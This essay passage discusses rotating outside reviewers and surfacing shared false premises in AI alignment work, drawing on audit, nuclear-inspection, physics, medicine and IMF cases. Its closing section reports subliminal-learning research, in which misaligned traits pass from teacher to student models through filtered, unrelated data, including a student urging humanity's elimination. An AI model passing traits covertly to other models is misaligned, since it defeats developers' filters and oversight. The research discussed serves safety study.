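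*Does mandatory rotation of audit partners improve audit quality?* (Lennox, Wu and Zhang, 2014) used Chinese records of the corrections that auditors made to companies' accounts. According to ACCA (2018), a professional body for accountants, auditors made corrections in 66% of the years that rotation did not affect, compared with 75% of new partners' first years and 77% of departing partners' last years. Nearly twice as many corrections lowered a company's profit as raised it, and those that lowered it did so by 16.2% on average.

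The rise in the last year can't come from a fresh look, because the departing partner had been there for years. Supporters of rotation call it a peer-review effect, because partners take more care when they know a successor will soon see their work. A partner who corrects more errors in the final year could presumably have seen them earlier. At least half of the benefit in this study therefore seems to come from the expectation of scrutiny, which doesn't help expose a premise that neither partner can see.

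Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2017), in *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation*, used confidential data from the regulator of American auditors to follow 3,333 clients of six large audit firms from 2008 to 2014. There were 3,852 changes of partner in that period, 62% of them mandatory. They measured audit quality using measures such as signs that managers had manipulated earnings, later corrections to published accounts, warnings about a company's financial controls, and faults that inspectors found in the audits.

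Only one measure showed a clear trend over the partner's term. Companies announced corrections to their published accounts in 6% of all years, and the chance of an announcement fell by about half a percentage point with each further year of the term. That could mean that new partners spot their predecessors' mistakes. Overall, Gipper and colleagues concluded that there was little support for the idea that new partners bring a fresh look. They reached the same conclusion in the version published in 2021, *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*.

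### Why the two audit studies disagree

Lennox and colleagues had data on the corrections auditors made during the audit, while Gipper and colleagues mostly had data on the published accounts and what went wrong later. A new partner could correct many small errors without much effect on rare events, such as a company having to correct its annual report.

The settings also differ. Lawsuits, inspections and close attention from investors discourage American auditors from going easy on a client. In China, Zhang told ACCA, long relationships may lead to collusion. Bandyopadhyay, Chen and Yu (2014), in *Mandatory audit partner rotation, audit market concentration, and audit quality*, compared Chinese provinces and found a pattern that fits this explanation. Among 273 listed companies, audits improved most after rotation in provinces with less developed legal systems and many competing audit firms.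 They did not improve where legal conventions were more developed or a few large firms dominated.

Finally, the American rule already applied to every company in the sample, so the researchers could compare a partner's first year with the fifth but not with the tenth. They acknowledge that audits might be just as good under a longer limit. Their results don't show what would happen with no limit.

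For large clients, the incoming audit partner often shadows the outgoing one before taking over. Gipper and colleagues inferred this from the partners' hours and see it as a way to avoid disruption. Shadowing may also partly explain the missing fresh look, because someone who learns a client from the last partner is likely to learn that partner's view of it, though the study did not test this.

Larger changes had larger effects. When the lead partner and the reviewing partner changed together, an announced correction in the first year was about two percentage points more likely than after other changes. When a company switched to a new audit firm, inspectors were about 14 points more likely to find faults in the first year's audit, probably because the new auditors did not yet know the client. Companies don't change auditors at random, so earlier trouble may explain some of this. Even so,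 replacing every reviewer at once will probably make reviews worse for a while.

### Teams that stay together

Rotation can also apply to the people who do the work. Katz (1980), in *The Influence of Group Longevity on Project Communication and Project Performance*, compared 50 research and development groups by how long their members had worked together on average. Groups with more stable membership were more isolated from important sources of information inside and outside their organisation. Katz reported in the 1982 version that this loss of communication harmed their technical performance. The loss depended more on the mix of old and new members than on how long each engineer had been there, so a group may benefit from a few newcomers even if most of its members stay.

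In *An Empirical Test of the Not Invented Here (NIH) Syndrome*, Katz and Allen (1980) used the same 50 groups to examine a common belief among engineers that a group that stays together for several years comes to think it has a monopoly on knowledge in its speciality and stops considering what outsiders might offer. In their 1982 published paper, performance rose until members had been together for about a year and a half, and had fallen noticeably by five years.

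Katz observed existing groups, so other differences between them may explain part of the decline. For example, a company may move its best engineers to new projects and leave the rest together. In *The Influence of Group Longevity on Project Member Responses to Their Work*, Katz (1983) also noted that nobody yet knew how the few successful stable groups, if there were any, stayed effective.

An experiment can rule out the first of these problems because the researchers choose which groups change members. Hoon-Seok Choi and Leigh Thompson did this in *Old Wine in a New Bottle* (2005). They asked small groups to generate ideas and replaced a member in some of them. The groups with a new member produced more ideas, and more different kinds of ideas, than groups that stayed the same. A second experiment suggested that newcomers also made the remaining members more creative. This is encouraging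 for a team that has run out of objections to its own plan, but the experiments counted ideas and did not test whether anyone noticed a false assumption.

### Inspectors at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed inspectors at nuclear plants since 1978. They work at the same plant every day and usually live nearby, so the NRC worries that they will become loyal to the people they inspect. The embedded evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit will be in a similar position.

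According to Callan (1997), *Discussion of Resident Inspector Demographics and the Balance Between Expertise and Objectivity*, the NRC at first limited resident inspectors to three years at one plant. It raised the limit to five years in 1981, when high mortgage rates made moving expensive and many inspectors were leaving. In the late 1990s it began a trial of seven years, partly to save money on relocation, and NRC (2022) gives seven years as the limit. The NRC also discourages inspectors from socialising with plant employees, and its *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities* (2025) requires them to spend at least a week a year inspecting another site.

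The 2025 document defines objectivity as freedom from partiality and from antagonism towards the plant. A loyal inspector may see a fault and give the plant the benefit of the doubt, and a replacement with the same training but no friends there can correct this. Callan claims that a new inspector also provides a fresh "set of eyes", but offers no measurements to support this.

His figures do show how a limit can go wrong. In November 1997, inspectors below senior rank had been at their current plant for an average of only 1.36 years, far less than the five allowed, because so many had left or been promoted. The programme lost 39 of about 175 inspectors in one year, and the NRC often sent recruits to plants within six months of hiring them, before they had finished qualifying. A limit on how long reviewers stay helps only if the organisation can find and train their replacements.

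### What a change of reviewer can reach

None of these studies tested reviewers from a different field. Audit partners at every firm learn the same accounting principles, and NRC inspectors all learn the same regulations. Companies correct their published accounts because the accounts departed from accepted accounting principles. If a principle were mistaken, a new partner would apply it too, and counting corrections would not reveal the mistake.

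The evidence therefore supports rotation within a field as a remedy for familiarity and loyalty, at least where other safeguards are weak. It gives no reason to expect such rotation to expose a premise the whole field shares. In the formula for missed premises, five alignment researchers find no more by reviewing in turn than by reviewing together. To find a shared premise, the group has to rotate in reviewers from other fields. No study shows that this works either, but the argument for it is the same as the argument for choosing an outsider.

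### How long an outsider should serve

For an alignment group, the best length for a reviewer's term depends on how quickly an outsider absorbs the field's premises and how much the outsider has to relearn for each release. Suppose an outsider needs four days to learn how the group's tests work and two days to review a release, and has a 30% chance after each review of absorbing one of the field's premises if they do not yet hold it. The chance that the outsider still does not hold that premise is 100% at the first review, 70% at the second, 49% at the third and 34% at the fourth.

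Two reviews by the same outsider are therefore worth 1 + 0.7 = 1.7 reviews by someone who does not hold the premise. If everything the outsider learned stays current, the two reviews take 4 + 2 + 2 = 8 days, which gives 21.3 such reviews per 100 days of the outsider's time. But systems and methods in alignment research can change within months. If half of what the outsider learned is out of date by the next release, they need two more days to catch up, and the rate falls to 17.0.

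| Releases in a term | Nothing goes out of date | Half goes out of date | Everything goes out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| 2 | 21.3 | 17.0 | 14.2 |
| 3 | 21.9 | 15.6 | 12.2 |
| 4 | 21.1 | 14.1 | 10.6 |

The best term is shorter in a field that changes faster, because the group saves less by keeping someone who already knows the tests. In a slow field the best term here is three releases. If half the knowledge goes out of date, one release and two are about equally good. The calculation assumes a second review is as useful as the first. This favours longer terms, because an outsider will probably ask the most obvious questions the first time.

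The numbers are invented, but a group can replace them with its own by recording how many days each outsider spends learning and checking the log of questions for when the outsider starts giving the team's answers.

Two releases is a reasonable term to start with, because the outsider can then check whether the team acted on the first set of objections. If the team replaces its testing method entirely, it should bring in a new outsider at once.

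### A schedule for two years

Suppose the group releases a model every four months and has four reviewers, two from the field and two outsiders. Each outsider serves for two releases, with staggered terms, so one new outsider joins for each release. The letters in this invented schedule stand for alignment researchers from other organisations.

| Release | Alignment researchers | First outsider | Second outsider |
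|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and B | Drug safety | Psychological testing |
| 2 | A and B | Drug safety | Accident investigation |
| 3 | A and B, while C learns | Aircraft certification | Accident investigation |
| 4 | B and C | Aircraft certification | Anthropology |
| 5 | B and C | Auditing | Anthropology |
| 6 | B and C, while D learns | Auditing | Survey statistics |

Half of the reviewers are outsiders, which is more than most groups would choose, but the two alignment researchers are enough to catch most technical mistakes. The researchers serve longer than the outsiders because they already hold the field's premises. They could become loyal to the team, but that probably takes longer than absorbing premises does. Only one researcher leaves at a time, so somebody always remembers the earlier reviews.

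Seven outsiders take part over the two years. If each has an independent 30% chance of spotting any given shared premise, together they will miss about 8% of those premises. Two permanent outsiders would miss 49%, if they spot nothing new on later looks. The true difference is probably smaller, since some premises are hard for outsiders from any field to notice.

Alignment researchers and outsiders should have different handovers. NRC (2026) allows about three months for a new resident inspector at a nuclear fuel facility to work alongside the old one. A similar overlap is sensible for the alignment researchers, who need to know the history of the plan. A new outsider should not shadow anybody. They should meet their predecessor only after the cold reading, for an hour or two, to go through the questions that the team never properly answered.

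If half of the knowledge goes out of date between releases, rotation adds only about six days of outsiders' time a year, because permanent outsiders also have to keep up with the changes. Each release takes six days of a new outsider's time and four days of the other outsider's, or 30 days a year, while two permanent outsiders would need 24 days a year once they had learned the basics. The team also has to explain the tests again, and the organiser has to find three new people a year. The search is probably the hardest part, so the organiser should start looking at least two releases ahead.

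The group can also swap one member a year with a team that does different work, such as the one that handles user complaints. This is less urgent than rotating the outsiders, because few alignment teams have reached the five years at which Katz and Allen saw a decline.

### Returning and leaving early

A break doesn't always restore a reviewer's independence. In China, audit partners could return to a client after two years away. Firth, Rui and Wu (2012), in *Rotate back or not after mandatory audit partner rotation?*, found that those who returned tended to treat their former clients more favourably. Companies whose accounts had needed larger corrections just before the two years ended were also more likely to get their old partner back. An outsider who has absorbed the field's premises is even less likely to lose them during a break, so a reviewer who returns should count as an alignment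 researcher rather than an outsider.

The team should also have no power to end a reviewer's term, and whoever does end one early should put the reason in writing and let the reviewer reply. Gipper and colleagues mention two partners whose firms removed them from audits before the limit, Carl Bass at Enron and Ronald Safran at Xerox, as examples of what may happen when a partner challenges a client's accounting. In their own data, inspectors had more often found serious faults in an audit in the year before an unexplained early change, which suggests that firms also remove partners who do poor work. An organiser who hears only that a reviewer "wasn't a good fit" cannot tell whether the reviewer was removed for challenging the team or for doing poor work.

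## Testing a premise that has been found and acting on it

By the end of its reviews, the alignment team may have a hundred questions and objections to its release plan. Most will be misunderstandings that a sentence can clear up, and many of the rest will be disagreements that the field has had for years. One or two may concern a shared premise that is false. Four steps help to separate these from the others and to make sure that somebody acts on them:

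1. State the premise in words that the people who hold it accept.
2. Ask which plans would change if it were false.
3. Find or design a test whose result depends on it.
4. Name the person who decides what to do, and the date.

Nobody has tested these steps as a set, but the history of science and of institutions shows what happens when one is missing.

### Working through the steps

Suppose a reviewer writes, "The team thinks its tests are perfect." The team will dismiss the objection because none of them thinks that. After some discussion, they might accept a different sentence, "Serious misbehaviour will be at most ten times as common in use as it was in the tests," and can then look for evidence for it. If the team rejects every wording, the reviewer should point to the step of the plan that seems to need the premise and ask what else supports it. Sometimes the team has a good answer,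 and the objection was a misunderstanding.

The second step rules out many old disagreements. Researchers have argued for years about whether language models understand what they write, but the team would run the same tests and release the model in the same way whoever was right. If misbehaviour might be a hundred times as common in use as in tests, the team would release the model to a few users first. It should write down this change of plan before it tests the premise, because people who have seen an unwelcome result can easily find reasons to carry on. A premise that the whole field shares will also affect other organisations' plans, so the team should tell them what it finds.

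The third step fails most often because a team chooses a test that would probably give the same result whether the premise is true or false. Suppose a team is 80% confident in the premise. If the model has a 99% chance of passing the team's usual tests when the premise is true and a 95% chance when it is false, a pass raises that confidence only to about 81%. A closely monitored release to a small share of users might have a 90% chance of going well if the premise is true and a 20% chance if it is false. A good result would then raise the team's confidence from 80% to about 95%, and a bad one would lower it to about 33%. These figures are invented, but a team can estimate its own before running a test.

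Finally, the named person who can change or delay the release needs a deadline for deciding. The plan should also state what happens if no test has been run by then. Otherwise the release will go ahead as though the test had come out well.

### Grete Hermann and von Neumann's proof

Quantum mechanics gives only probabilities for the results of many measurements. Some physicists hoped that particles have additional properties, called hidden variables, that determine each result in advance. In 1932 the mathematician John von Neumann published a proof that most physicists thought ruled them out.

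One step of the proof concerns quantities that nobody can measure together, such as a particle's spin in two directions at right angles. Call these spins X and Y. An experimenter measures either one with a magnet pointing in its direction, and the result is always +1 or −1 in suitable units. Measuring X disturbs Y, so nobody can find X + Y for a particle by measuring one and then the other. Instead, the experimenter points the magnet halfway between the two directions and multiplies the result by √2, so the sum is always +1.41 or −1.41.

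In quantum mechanics, the average of X + Y over many particles equals the average of X plus the average of Y. Von Neumann assumed that this holds for any collection of particles, including one in which every particle has the same hidden variables. These particles would all give the same result, so the average would equal that result, and the individual values would have to add up too. But X and Y are each +1 or −1, so their sum can only be 2, 0 or −2, never the 1.41 that a measurement of X + Y can give. Von Neumann concluded that no such collection exists.

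In a 1935 essay, Grete Hermann, a philosopher who had trained in mathematics under Emmy Noether, identified the unsupported step. Physicists had good evidence that averages add up in the collections that quantum mechanics describes, but none that they add up in collections sorted by hidden variables. Measuring X + Y requires a separate experiment with the magnet in a third position, so a single particle's result for X + Y need not equal the sum of its results for X and Y.

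For example, take many particles prepared so that X is always +1. Y is then +1 or −1 equally often, so adding the two gives 2 or 0, with an average of 1. With the magnet in the halfway position, the experimenter gets +1.41 from about 85% of particles and −1.41 from the other 15%. The average is again 1, so the averages add up even though an individual result is never 2 or 0.

Hidden variables can produce exactly these figures. Suppose an experimenter prepares each particle in a known direction n, and the particle also has a random hidden direction m. A magnet pointing in direction a gives +1 if (n + m)·a is positive and −1 if it is negative. Since m·a is equally likely to lie anywhere between −1 and 1, the chance of +1 is (1 + n·a)/2, as quantum mechanics predicts. The physicist John Bell published a model of this kind for a single spin in 1966, in an article that identified the same gap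 in von Neumann's proof. *Homer nodded* (Mermin and Schack, 2018) reports that Bell did not know of Hermann's criticism.

### Why nobody acted on Hermann's objection

According to *Grete Hermann* (2008), physicists almost completely ignored Hermann's refutation of von Neumann's proof for nearly 30 years and kept citing the proof. Von Neumann's reputation may partly explain this, but not fully. Hermann published the full essay in a philosophical series that few physicists read, and omitted the criticism from a shorter version for a scientific weekly. She also left Germany within a few years because of her opposition to the Nazis.

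Her own conclusion made the objection easier to ignore. She argued that physicists did not need to look for hidden variables, because quantum mechanics already lets them trace the causes of a result after the event. So a physicist who accepted everything she wrote would have carried on as before.

That changed in 1952, when David Bohm published a hidden-variable theory that gave the same predictions as quantum mechanics. If the theory worked, the proof could not mean what physicists thought it did, and Bell set out to find the reason. He also worked out what hidden-variable theories could and could not do. His 1964 theorem gave experimenters a quantity to measure on pairs of distant particles, and they have been measuring it since the 1970s. Hermann's criticism of the proof was correct, but it had not given physicists a new theory to study or an experiment to run.

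### Was von Neumann wrong?

The philosopher Jeffrey Bub argued in *Von Neumann's 'No Hidden Variables' Proof* (2010) that Bell had misread the proof, and Dennis Dieks extended the defence to cover Hermann's criticism in *Von Neumann's Impossibility Proof* (2018). On this reading, von Neumann defined X + Y as the quantity whose average is the sum of the averages of X and Y, so additivity is true by definition. The proof then shows only that a hidden-variable theory cannot represent physical quantities the way quantum mechanics does, and von Neumann never claimed that hidden variables were impossible.

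Mermin and Schack reject this defence, arguing that a hidden-variable theory can violate one of von Neumann's assumptions while leaving the rest of quantum mechanics intact, and that von Neumann failed to point this out. Mermin summarised their reply when he reposted his 1993 review, *Hidden Variables and the Two Theorems of John Bell*.

*Hidden Variables* (2024) proposes that readers mistook von Neumann's analysis for an impossibility proof, possibly because of a mistranslation of the German word *prüfen* (to test or check). It adds that Bohm's theory required a major modification of quantum mechanics, as von Neumann had said such a theory would. It also says that nobody has yet produced a successful hidden-variable theory with testable consequences of its own.

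The spin model supports Mermin and Schack, since it gives up additivity only for individual particles and still gets every probability right. If von Neumann meant only what Bub and Dieks suggest, his proof has no gap, but most physicists drew the wrong conclusion from it for thirty years. Hermann was therefore right to criticize the premise that mattered in practice, that von Neumann had shown hidden variables to be impossible. Von Neumann lived until 1957, so for more than twenty years after her essay somebody could have asked him exactly what he had concluded.

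### The sterile stomach

For much of the twentieth century, doctors assumed that the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to live in. They blamed ulcers on excess acid and stress, and treated them with drugs that reduce acid. Several pathologists had reported spiral bacteria in stomach tissue, but in 1954 the American gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer seemed to settle the matter when he found none in biopsies from 1,180 patients. He concluded that the earlier reports came from contamination.

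Even with a sample of 1,180, Palmer would probably have found few or none of these bacteria whether or not they were there, because he used an ordinary stain that shows them poorly. Physicists made a similar mistake about parity when they relied on beta-decay measurements that could not have revealed a violation.

In 1979 Robin Warren, a pathologist in Perth, Australia, noticed curved bacteria in a biopsy and found that a silver stain made them much easier to see. Barry Marshall, a trainee doctor, joined him two years later. At first they could not grow the bacteria, because the laboratory threw away culture plates after two days, as was normal for other samples. Over Easter 1982 some plates stayed in the incubator for five days, and colonies appeared. In 1984 Marshall and Warren reported that 58 of 100 patients who came for a stomach examination had the bacteria, including almost all those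 with ulcers.

Doctors had sound reasons to doubt that the bacteria caused ulcers. The bacteria might have colonised ulcers that already existed, and many infected people had no ulcer. Marshall drank a culture and developed an inflamed stomach. This showed that the bacteria could infect a healthy person, but he didn't get an ulcer.

Clinical trials of relapse changed doctors' minds. Drugs that reduced acid healed most ulcers, but the ulcers usually came back after treatment stopped. If acid alone caused ulcers, killing the bacteria should not affect how often they came back. Marshall's group published a trial in 1988 that compared patients whose bacteria were gone with patients whose bacteria remained. Trials by David Graham's group in 1992 and Enno Hentschel's in 1993 compared patients given antibacterial treatment with patients given only an acid-reducing drug.

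| Trial | Relapse when the bacteria remained, or without antibacterial treatment | Relapse when the bacteria had gone, or with treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Marshall's group, 1988 | 84% | 21% |
| Graham's group, 1992 (duodenal ulcers) | 95% | 12% |
| Hentschel's group, 1993 | 86% | 8% |

In February 1994, about ten years after the 1984 paper, the idea gained acceptance when a panel convened by the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for ulcer patients with the infection. Prejudice caused some of the delay, but each trial also had to follow its patients for about a year after treatment, and the most convincing trials came last.

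The trials persuaded doctors because they measured relapse, which doctors already cared about. A doctor could believe that bacteria live in the stomach without treating patients any differently. But if ulcers stop coming back after two weeks of antibiotics, it makes little sense to prescribe acid-reducing drugs for years.

### Warnings before the 2008 financial crisis

In an institution, a correct warning can have no effect even when it comes from a senior person. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) monitors the world economy and is supposed to warn governments of danger. In 2011 its Independent Evaluation Office found that the IMF had given few clear warnings from 2004 to 2007, before the financial crisis, and that its main message had been continued optimism. In 2007, for example, IMF staff called Iceland's medium-term prospects "enviable", although the country's banks had grown to many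 times the size of its economy. The banks collapsed the following year.

The evaluators blamed both groupthink and a shared belief that a major financial crisis in a large, rich economy was unlikely. Most of the economists were macroeconomists with similar training, and the models they favoured included little about banks. They tended to assume that market discipline and self-regulation would keep financial institutions out of serious trouble. Some staff also felt that there were limits to how much they could criticise the largest member countries. The IMF therefore had both people who kept quiet and a premise that hardly anyone doubted, which are two of the conditions that an organiser needs to tell apart.

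Raghuram Rajan, the IMF's chief economist, did doubt it. In August 2005 he told a meeting of central bankers that financial firms had incentives to take risks that might not show up for years. The evaluators found that his analysis had little effect on the IMF's work programme or its main publications. A separate IMF publication on financial markets discussed some of the dangers, but the main economic forecasts kept their optimistic headline, and the IMF's review process did not connect the two.

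Rajan had status and inside knowledge, so Hermann's difficulties do not explain what happened to him. Like the Israeli unit's papers on Hamas, his warning went to people who did not have to respond to it. Nobody was assigned to work out which of the IMF's judgments, such as its praise for particular countries' banks, would change if he was right, and to report back by a set date.

The evaluators recommended inviting outside analysts to challenge the IMF's board and managers, and hiring more people with financial-market experience. Both steps would probably bring in people who hold different premises. But the evaluators were studying a single failure in hindsight, and a chief economist's warnings are not always right. An institution that rewrote its forecasts after every warning would also do badly. Answering the warning in writing would have taken much less work than making a new forecast,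 and the staff would have had to explain why they expected banks to cope.

### Does alignment research assume that values converge?

In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), mostly from Google DeepMind, claim to have found a shared premise in alignment research. They call it the Axiom of Rational Convergence. It holds that rational people with enough time, information and freedom from bias would eventually agree on a single ethics. They say the premise is often unstated and find it especially in the rationalist community. They compare it to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines. Geometers can replace that axiom and get a different but consistent geometry, and Leibo and colleagues think alignment researchers can likewise drop convergence and treat lasting disagreement as normal. Designers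 would then try to help people with different values live together, for instance by letting communities adapt an AI system to their own norms.

Leibo and colleagues' main example is coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI act on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. His 2004 essay illustrates this with Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so Fred's volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is to have box B. Leibo and colleagues argue that the proposal treats disagreements as mistakes that better reasoning would remove.

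When they posted a version of the paper online, several readers from the alignment community denied holding the premise. One wrote that values are free parameters, so perfectly rational people can want different things, and that Yudkowsky's proposal acts only where people's values agree. Another pointed out that alignment researchers disagree about most things, and that most of them see the problem as getting an AI to share human goals, with no objective morality to find.

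In its replies, Leibo's group argued that people may say they distinguish human goals from objective morality and still combine the two in their plans. It also argued that what looks like agreement to researchers in one culture may look like an imposition to people in another, because people can't easily tell which of their own moral rules are universal.

### Applying the steps to the dispute

Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) does not support the wording that Leibo and colleagues chose. They quote his definition up to "had grown up farther together" and replace the rest with "[etc...]". The omitted text begins "where the extrapolation converges rather than diverges". Where people's future wishes are unpredictable, Yudkowsky wants the AI to leave options open. Where they conflict, he thinks opposition should count for more than support. He also allows that a strong, settled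 preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%. If human wishes prove too chaotic to extrapolate, the attempt should "fail visibly and safely".

Yudkowsky's community also recognises the premise that human values will converge, and openly discusses that they may not. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists this possibility among the proposal's main problems, and adds that Yudkowsky considered his essay on it obsolete almost as soon as he had published it.

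But Leibo and colleagues have a better point, which different wording would make clearer. They note that careful versions of the proposal allow for great uncertainty about the result, but object that even these put idealised wishes above the ones people actually express. Yudkowsky would probably accept that description. The claim that idealised wishes should come first is about which wishes ought to count, so no experiment can show it to be false, and people have to argue about it.

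Looking at how researchers train models is a more useful way to find out what ordinary alignment work assumes. For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. By their count, 79% did not define or describe values, 82% used people's preferences as a stand-in for values, and 91% did not identify whose values they meant. They also found that 87% relied on utility maximisation, which means training a model to score as highly as possible on a single scale.

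Some of this is unsurprising, because every paper in the sample cites at least one of four well-known papers, mostly about training models on human preferences. As Smart and colleagues acknowledge, utility maximisation is built into that method. The coders agreed only 54% of the time on whether a paper treats value as one thing or several, which was the question closest to the dispute. Reading papers is therefore a poor way to settle whether the field assumes convergence.

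Smart and colleagues also quote a 2023 paper on supervising very capable models, which assumes that researchers don't need to solve "hard philosophical questions of human values" before aligning a model that does research. That plan doesn't change if values never converge, at least until somebody has to decide what the resulting system is for.

Training on pooled ratings does depend on a related premise. In a common method, people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model (a program that scores answers) learns a score for each. If the scores of two answers differ by d, the method assumes that a person prefers the higher-scoring one with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ). If 60% of ratings favour answer A over answer B, the method therefore gives A a lead of about 0.41. The lead is the same whether everyone is slightly unsure and picks A six times out of ten, or 60% of people firmly prefer A and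 40% firmly prefer B. The method thus treats a lasting disagreement as noise, much like the treatment Leibo and colleagues criticise, even if nobody on the team believes that the 40% would change their minds.

The dispute therefore contains at least three premises:

| Premise | Do its supposed holders accept the wording? | What would change if it were false |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal reasoning would lead everyone to one ethics | Mostly not | Any plan to have an AI discover that ethics and act on it |
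| What people would want if they knew more should outrank what they want now | Yudkowsky probably would | This is a moral claim, which people can reject but not test |
| A single score can represent what all users want | Many would, as an approximation | How a company collects ratings, and whether it trains one reward model or several |

Leibo and colleagues think convergence should be studied empirically, and they cite evidence that some disagreements persist even when people have more education and information. But a believer in ideal convergence can always reply that people needed more time, so testing the first premise would settle little.

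A company can test the third one by having people from several countries rate the same pairs of answers before and after they read the relevant facts and discuss them with people from the other countries. If individuals often change their ratings from one day to the next, much of the disagreement is noise. If the countries still differ after the discussion, a single score misrepresents some of them. If their ratings move closer together, that is modest evidence for convergence on those questions.

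The head of the team that collects the ratings could decide before the next round. For the release plan, the test would be relevant to who chooses the standard list of unwanted behaviours, a choice that nobody on the team could justify except by custom.

### Publishing the objections

Physicists who read von Neumann's book, or a textbook that cited it, saw the conclusion of his proof without Hermann's objection to it. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a code of eight principles that would make this less likely in alignment research. One would require researchers to publish the report of a critical review, or of attempts to break the result, alongside the main paper. Another would require at least one independent team to try to refute any major safety claim.

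Researchers have more duties when more depends on a claim. Exploratory work needs little more than clear labels for conjectures, while a claim that a company uses to justify releasing a model needs the full code. If researchers withhold something because it could help people do harm, a committee that includes outsiders must sign a public record of the reasons and set a date or condition for reconsidering. Anyone can contest the restriction, and a second committee with at least half its members new then reviews it. Funders and journals would pick some claims by lottery for independent checking, so a laboratory could not steer the checkers towards its safest work. Researchers would also keep a public list of reported errors for each published result.

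Navaie has some evidence that the code is needed. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its central claim. The sample is so small that the true share of papers citing one could be as high as about 28%, and Navaie classified the papers alone. In a separate test of the scoring system on eight influential papers, a second person scored three of them and agreed with 83% of the scores. Navaie's summary puts independent verification near zero in every group of papers, but in the table of results three of the four groups average 0.75 or 1 out of 2. Navaie describes the code as a proposal and says nobody has yet tested its effect on research.

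The proposal deals better with lost objections than with unseen premises. An independent team from the same field can repeat a study perfectly while sharing its assumptions. The eighth principle includes cross-disciplinary audits, but its scoring rules leave them out, so a paper could get full marks without anyone from another field having read it. The scoring rules for red-teaming cover threats and attack methods, which suits attacks on a model better than attacks on a plan.

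The costs could also discourage laboratories from adopting the code, because one that adopted it alone would pay for hostile checks while its competitors did not. Navaie suggests that conferences could require the checks before accepting safety papers, and that funders could set aside 5% to 10% of their safety budgets for teams that want to refute prominent claims.

A laboratory that wants to start sooner can publish its red team's findings with two extra entries for each. The first is the premise that the finding attacks, in words the research team has accepted. The second is the name of the person who will answer the finding, with a date. The laboratory could withhold details that would help someone misuse the model, since the premise seldom contains any.

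## A worked example from alignment research, with an estimate of what was missed

Developers often train a new AI model, the student, to imitate text written by an existing model, the teacher. This is called distillation, and they usually do it because the student is cheaper to run. Suppose that in early 2025 an alignment team has a capable teacher with one unwanted trait, a tendency to give malicious advice. The team plans to have the teacher write data on harmless subjects, filter out everything related to the trait, and train the student on the rest.

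The plan, which looked sound at the time, relies on the premise that a trait passes from one model to another only through content that looks related to the trait. In July 2025, researchers showed that this premise is false.

### The subliminal learning experiments

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave that name to cases where a model picks up a trait from data whose meaning is unrelated to the trait. They gave a copy of a base model a trait, either by instructing it (for example, to love owls) or by fine-tuning it, and had this teacher continue sequences of numbers. They discarded every answer that broke a strict format, so no words remained, and fine-tuned another copy of the base model on the rest. They then asked this student questions such as what its favourite animal was.

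*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the filter removed 23% to 38% of the number data and that each student trained on 10,000 of the remaining examples. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), students named their teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students whose teacher had no favourite.

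Code and written-out reasoning on maths problems also transmitted traits, and the traits transmitted included harmful ones as well as a fondness for owls. Students of a misaligned teacher gave harmful answers even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations, such as 666, from the training data. Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* reports that one student said the best way to end suffering was to eliminate humanity.

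The filter could have missed something, so Cloud and colleagues asked language models to find the hidden trait in the data and read many examples themselves. Neither method worked reliably. They also tried students with a different base model. Numbers written by a version of GPT-4.1 nano affected other copies of GPT-4.1 nano but not Qwen2.5, which suggests that the numbers had no general connection to owls. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o affected each other, probably because OpenAI had trained both from the same starting point.

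The researchers also proved that one sufficiently small training step on any output of the teacher moves the student towards the teacher, provided that both started from the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts). The proof is simplest for a student that minimises squared error. Suppose the teacher's weights are the base model's plus a small change Δ. On a given input, the teacher's output then differs from the base model's by about JΔ, where J is the matrix of how much each output shifts when each weight shifts. A training step of size η changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ. The inner product of this change with Δ, which shows whether the two point the same way, is η|JΔ|², which cannot be negative whether the input is a poem or a list of digits.

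The proof covers only one small step, and it doesn't guarantee that the student picks up the part of Δ responsible for the trait. But it explains why the base model matters, because Δ has no particular meaning for a student that started from other weights.

### What later work changed

The plan uses ordinary text, not numbers. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) tested a setup closer to this. They told GPT-4.1 nano to love dolphins and had it paraphrase sentences on unrelated subjects. Another model discarded any paraphrase that changed the meaning. Student models trained on the remaining paraphrases chose dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than students of a neutral teacher. When the sentences attacked dolphins, the gain was still 18.1 points. The effect was weaker for eagles, very small for elephants and wolves, and not statistically significant for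 owls.

Other researchers doubted that the effect was robust. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) examined LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. The effect depended heavily on the add-on's size, called its rank. One model named wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training, 9.1% after training at rank 4 and 50.4% at rank 32. The effect faded at higher ranks and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. It also mostly disappeared when the student's standing instructions in the evaluation differed from those in training.

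Tang, Anand and Paulo (*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, 2026) found transfer when they trained all the weights of a small model, so transfer does not require LoRA. They also revised the condition that teacher and student must share a base model. They compared students with control students whose teachers had no trait, and counted the runs in which a student was more likely to name the target animal than any control was.

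| How teacher and student were related | Runs in which the student beat every control | Median gain in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
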